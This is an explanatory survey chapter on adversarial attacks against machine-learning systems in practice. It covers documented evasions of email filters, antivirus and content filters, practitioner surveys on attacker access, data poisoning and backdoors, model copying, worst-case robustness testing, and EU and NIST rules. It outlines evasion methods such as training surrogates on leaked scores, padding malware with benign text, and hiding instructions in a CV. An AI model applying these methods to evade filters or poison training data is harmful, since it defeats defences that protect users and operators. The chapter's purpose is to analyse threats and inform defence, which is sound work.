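Email filtering offers the closest match between a laboratory attack and an attack on a commercial product. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint's widely used email filter recorded its scores in message headers. They collected the scores, trained a surrogate model on them, and used it to find wording that the filter would score favourably. The US government's vulnerability database lists this as a security flaw. Papernot, Jha and colleagues used essentially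 the same method against image classifiers, but Proofpoint's filter also exposed its scores to the senders it was screening.

Malware detectors have failed in a similar way. Also in 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber studied an AI-based antivirus program from Cylance and found that it had a strong bias in favour of a particular video game. They added text from the game to 384 malicious programs, and the antivirus program accepted most of them. The added text did not change what the programs did, just as padding spam with ordinary words does not change the advertisement. Because the researchers had the product on their own computers, keeping its workings secret offered little protection.

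In both of these cases, researchers were testing a product. Criminals have usually exploited weaknesses in the system around the model. In a fraud that Shanghai prosecutors described in 2021, two people bought photographs of strangers, animated them, and fed the video to a tax service's face-recognition check in place of live camera footage. They then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million). In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in 2020 and 2021 and collected at least $3.4 million. He submitted forged driving licences that showed his own face, sometimes in a wig. The identity check correctly matched his face to the licences, so a face-recognition model with perfect robust accuracy would also have approved the claims.

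Attacks on content filters are closer to the rewording of spam. After a gunman broadcast the attack on mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. It blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, so about 300,000, or one in five, initially got through. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had edited the video to get past the filter, and others had filmed a screen, which also made the copies harder to match. The changes were often large and easy to see, but the video still showed what the uploaders wanted people to see.

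Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion more generally in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, which compared screenshots with the appearance of well-known websites. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The pages showed no sign that anyone had searched for the best possible change.

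These cases support Goodfellow's prediction that real attacks would not stay within the small-change limits of the standard experiments. The attackers made whatever changes were easy and did not affect their profit, and they stopped as soon as something worked. Criminals may also use gradients or surrogates, but investigators are least likely to recognise the most sophisticated evasions. A company that finds a blurred logo can see what happened, whereas a photograph altered within the 8/255 limit looks like any other photograph that its model got wrong.

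### Why reports are a biased sample

An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it and then decides, or is forced, to disclose it. If there are $N$ attacks of some kind, victims notice a share $d$, and they disclose a share $p$ of those, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N\,d\,p$$

The absence of reported backdoors in commercial models is weak evidence that there are none, because backdoors are hard to notice. Copying a model requires sending the victim huge numbers of queries, whereas a backdoor does nothing until somebody uses the trigger. Suppose there were 100 copying campaigns and 100 backdoors, and victims noticed half of the campaigns but only one of the backdoors. If they disclosed a fifth of what they noticed, the public would hear of ten copying campaigns and most likely no backdoors. These numbers are invented, but the true detection rates probably differ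 in the same direction.

Victims also choose what to disclose. Anthropic had reasons to publicise the copying of Claude, since in doing so it blamed foreign rivals and strengthened the case for a policy it already supported. Companies have less reason to announce a break-in that reveals their own carelessness. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public, and said the intruder had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

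Court cases have a different bias, because they over-represent the people who get caught. Ding left copies in a personal cloud account and made public plans for a competing business. The judge remarked that the theft was feeble, but that may be more typical of thieves who get caught than of insiders who steal from AI companies in general.

Reports can exaggerate as well. Activists want people to believe their poisoned data works, security companies sell protection against the attacks they publicise, and researchers who test a product choose one they expect to fail. Incident collections often mix such tests with real crimes, so the number of entries is weak evidence of how often criminals use each method.

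Compulsory and confidential reporting would reduce some of these biases. Just Security describes a bill, which a House committee advanced in April 2026, that would require the US government to identify who has carried out extraction attacks, document their methods and publish a list. It would also give companies a confidential channel to report attacks to the government. Companies currently share little about distillation even with one another, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law permits. The bill covers only copying, which victims are already more willing to discuss than any other attack.

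## What practitioners and official documents assume about attackers

Victims notice and disclose only some attacks, so researchers have also asked the people who build and defend machine-learning systems what they fear and what they let outsiders access. Laws and standards rest on their own assumptions about attackers, but seldom state them as a threat model.

### What organisations feared in 2020

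*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is a Microsoft study based on interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but 22 of the 25 that answered a question about tools said they lacked the right ones. (The introduction gives 25 of 28, which seems to be a slip.) Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

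The interviewers asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples. The rest chose backdoors or attacks that expose training data. The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so either a count is wrong or one organisation chose twice. Kumar and colleagues suspected that Tay, Microsoft's abusive chatbot, had made poisoning memorable, and a financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its choice.

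Many respondents assumed that somebody else had dealt with the problem. Security analysts expected popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to resist these attacks already, and a customer of a machine-learning service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The sample left out start-ups and leaned towards organisations that take security seriously, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

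### The access that papers assume and companies give

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data. About half had models in production. They were asked whether outsiders could access the training data, the parameters, the inputs and the outputs. In 32.8% of cases outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs, and in 25.1% they could access none of the four.

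The table compares these answers with what research papers assume. Its last column counts any access of the right kind, however little.

| Attack | What most papers assume | Systems that give outsiders this kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning to lower accuracy | Altering 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Altering 10–30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) and controlling a later input | 4.7% |
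| Adversarial examples, white-box | Knowing the parameters and choosing the input | 4.1% |
| Adversarial examples, black-box | 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Sending inputs and seeing outputs | 37.3% |
| Inferring properties of the training data | Knowing the parameters | 4.8% |

The low figures for poisoning cover only direct access to the finished training set. An attacker can also plant data at its source, so Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how much of their training data came from public sources. About 30% used no public data, 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources, and at most 11% took 10–30%, the range most papers study. They concluded that these papers assume too powerful an attacker.

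That is fair for attacks on average accuracy. If a company takes half its data from the web, one attacker will write only part of that half, so the survey's figures are upper limits on an attacker's share. For backdoors, though, even a small public share may be enough. A company that fine-tunes a model on 100,000 examples and takes 1% of them from public sources has 1,000 public examples, far more than the 50 to 90 poisoned ones that Souly and colleagues needed.

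More than a third of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range used in most papers on black-box adversarial examples. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever more are allowed, so this mismatch is smaller than it looks. The categories add up to about 24% of systems that such an attack could reach, and about 44% for an attack that needed only a handful of queries. Reducing the number of queries needed would therefore be a real gain for attackers.

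Over half of the respondents also worked with inputs of at most 1,000 features, far fewer than a photograph has. By the linear argument, the attacker's advantage over random noise would be about 388-fold for a colour image, 32-fold with 1,000 features and 10-fold with 100. Experiments on photographs may therefore exaggerate how easily tiny changes would fool a typical company's model.

Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access to their systems. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access depends on other factors, such as the business model. For example, a company that sells predictions has to let customers query its system.

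### What has moved since 2023

Some newer surveys are larger but less informative about attacks on models. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reported that 78% of organisations already face AI-enabled attacks. The sample was 536 IT and security professionals, according to Kiteworks' *2026 Survey* (2026). The 78% figure covers attackers who use AI to research victims, impersonate people and find data, which they can do to a company that has no model of its own. The survey summary uses the term "adversarial AI" for this, which is easy to confuse with adversarial machine learning.

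HiddenLayer surveyed more than 500 security professionals for its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026). It found that encryption, governance and secure deployment were becoming common for AI systems, while adversarial testing and AI incident response plans remained uneven. If so, companies have started to apply ordinary security to their models but have made less progress on attacks specific to machine learning. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

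*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But the study had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a 2023 conference, and ran six statistical tests. Neither of the two results for security would be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

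There is little sign that priorities have changed. The review *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes researchers as mostly studying evasion and practitioners as mostly worried about poisoning and model theft. But its evidence comes from earlier studies, including one in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks.

Surveys like these are good evidence of what people believe and how they set up their systems, but they cannot show how often attacks occur, because nobody can report an attack they missed. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but discarded the answers because they were spread so evenly around 50 on a scale of 1 to 100. An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found evidence that people had circumvented AI systems in practice, but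 volunteers who answer a security questionnaire are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

Practitioners in that survey also explained why they considered adversarial examples irrelevant. Some relied on access controls, some saw no relevance to their use of AI, and some doubted that there was an attacker (Grosse 2024, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*).

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

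Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta or in the security industry, developed these doubts more carefully in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argue that attackers face whole systems instead of single models and will choose whichever method takes the fewest resources, though they do not deny that gradient attacks work.

Their example of a whole system is Facebook's defence against spam. A post must pass checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity before it reaches a model that judges the content itself, which is the kind of model most papers attack. The check for automated behaviour blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check was responsible.

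To study how much effort attacks take, they analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors let them through. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed contestant used 608, so by the usual measure, the number of queries, the winning attack took much less effort. But the winners were two people who submitted their last attempt on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what rivals did, so 42 days overstates their effort. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with a program that took little human work. Query counts don't measure the time and expertise an attack requires.

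Their direct evidence is the phishing pages with blurred and cropped logos described earlier. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most-targeted websites, and two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. But an attacker who optimises a page against a detector tries to get it classified as harmless with high confidence, and a page that succeeded would not be in this sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers use gradients, and in their conference slides they answer the question in the title with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

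The case is stronger in some fields than in others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders cannot inspect these systems or easily query them, and the systems' input features constrain one another. Commercial image services accept queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on them were less effective than papers had reported.

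An attacker who doesn't use gradients can still be sophisticated. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same search as a gradient attack but with less guidance.

### The case for testing against the worst

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the checklist that recommended adaptive attacks, gives several reasons to test against stronger attackers than anyone has observed. One is to stop a real adversary. Another is to learn how badly a system could fail, which matters for a self-driving car even if nobody is attacking it. The checklist also says that the purpose of a test should determine its method, so a test of a spam filter whose model outsiders cannot reach should look quite different from a worst-case test of a car's vision system.

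*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains what a white-box test can tell a defender about other attackers. Write $R$ for the share of inputs on which a model holds up. Then, in principle,

$$R_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; R_{\text{white-box test}} \;\le\; R_{\text{weaker attacker}}$$

The first inequality holds because the test may miss an attack. The second holds because an attacker who knows less should not do better. If 70% of inputs survive a strong white-box test, at least 70% should survive an attacker who can only send queries, even one using a method not yet invented.

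Worst-case testing guards against attackers who know more than today's do, but only under two conditions. First, the test must use a strong attack, since even with access to the target's own slopes, a one-step attack did worse than Papernot and colleagues' surrogate attack. Second, real attackers must stay within the test's limits on what can change, so the test does not cover someone who uses a different kind of trick, such as cropping a logo.

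Protection also costs something. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), extend the earlier comparison between ordinary and robust models by adding the price of each mistake. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. If every attack defeats the ordinary model, and the robust one does as well on attacks as on anything else, the two models cost the same when

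$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm avoided when attacks fail, and the right side is the harm from additional ordinary mistakes. If robustness lowers accuracy from 95% to 87%, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, attackers would have to send 8.4% of all inputs before robustness was worthwhile. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.09%, or about one input in 1,100. Including training costs would raise the threshold.

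Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust models and should rely on cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to open an account, auditing a random sample of predictions, and signing training data cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. This advice is sensible for many companies, but it depends on their judgement of how likely each attack is. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for every kind of attacker, which is hard to reconcile with backdoors that need only 250 documents. They also doubt that anybody would steal a model instead of building one, but later reports of copying on a huge scale suggest that some companies find it worthwhile.

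### When everyone has the weights

Both sides of this argument mostly have closed systems in mind. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so white-box access is the normal case. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers can easily learn everything about an open system. Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical in general, but they make exceptions for stolen models and for products that users run on their own machines, like the Cylance antivirus program.

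These exceptions may cover more companies than they seem to. Only 7.7% of Grosse and colleagues' respondents said their model was publicly available, but 48.1% fine-tuned a third-party model. If that third-party model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate to prepare attacks, though fine-tuning may weaken them. Even a less closely related surrogate can be enough. In 2026, researchers fooled commercial models with photographs they had altered using public versions of CLIP.

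If attackers choose the method that takes the least money and effort, they have little reason to avoid gradients once they can download a model for free instead of probing one for weeks. Facebook's check for automated behaviour would not detect an attacker who did all the searching offline, although its checks on accounts and activity would still help.

However, open weights do not make every gradient attack worthwhile. Someone who wants forbidden answers from an open model can retrain a private copy to give them rather than trick it. Gradients are more useful against a model that someone else runs, such as a shopping assistant that reads sellers' pictures. A company that builds such a product on an open model should treat a white-box test as a test against an ordinary attacker. It should also test cropped logos and reworded text, which the white-box test leaves out.

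### The NIST taxonomy as a threat model

The 2025 NIST document by Vassilev and colleagues is for everyone who designs, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems. It covers attackers in general, from those who can only send queries to those who control the source code.

The NIST document imposes no duties and therefore has no compliance date. NIST intends it to give later standards and practice guides a common language, which the field needs because papers label attackers inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that called an attacker "white-box" and another that called an attacker with the same knowledge "gray-box". They recommended dropping these labels and stating for each component whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or absent. Hyrum Anderson worked on both their paper and the NIST document, but NIST kept the labels and defined them.

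As a threat model, the taxonomy is most useful for checking that a provider has not forgotten an attack. It gives no estimate of how often people attempt each attack or what an attempt costs, so a provider still has to decide which attacks to plan for.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary spam filter is probably not covered. Paragraph 5, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality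 attacks and model flaws.

That first sentence describes an attacker who is an outsider and wants to change what the system does. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV fits this description reasonably well, though the applicant is authorised to send the CV. An employee who tampers with the training data is not obviously a third party. Copying a model changes neither its outputs nor its performance, so the paragraph covers theft only under "confidentiality attacks", a term it does not explain.

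Grosse and colleagues consider "where appropriate" crucial, because outsiders have much more access to some systems than to others. A provider whose model accepts no outside queries has little reason to defend against extraction through queries. But the phrase also lets providers make the first judgement about what is appropriate, and the surveys suggest that many of them know little about these attacks.

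These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

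Those standards will have to supply most of the measurement. Article 15 requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and no number of poisoned examples or queries that a system must withstand. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for a provider of hiring software, such as which robustness techniques it uses, whether it runs automated penetration tests, and what contractual safeguards cover a general-purpose model bought from another company. A provider could answer these questions without knowing how often an attack would succeed.

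Asking for a test score would help only if the tests were reliable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistent methods can distort measurements of robustness and invalidate any certificate based on them. A provider that tested its model against a weak attack would get a better score than a competitor that used a strong one, even if the two models were equally fragile.
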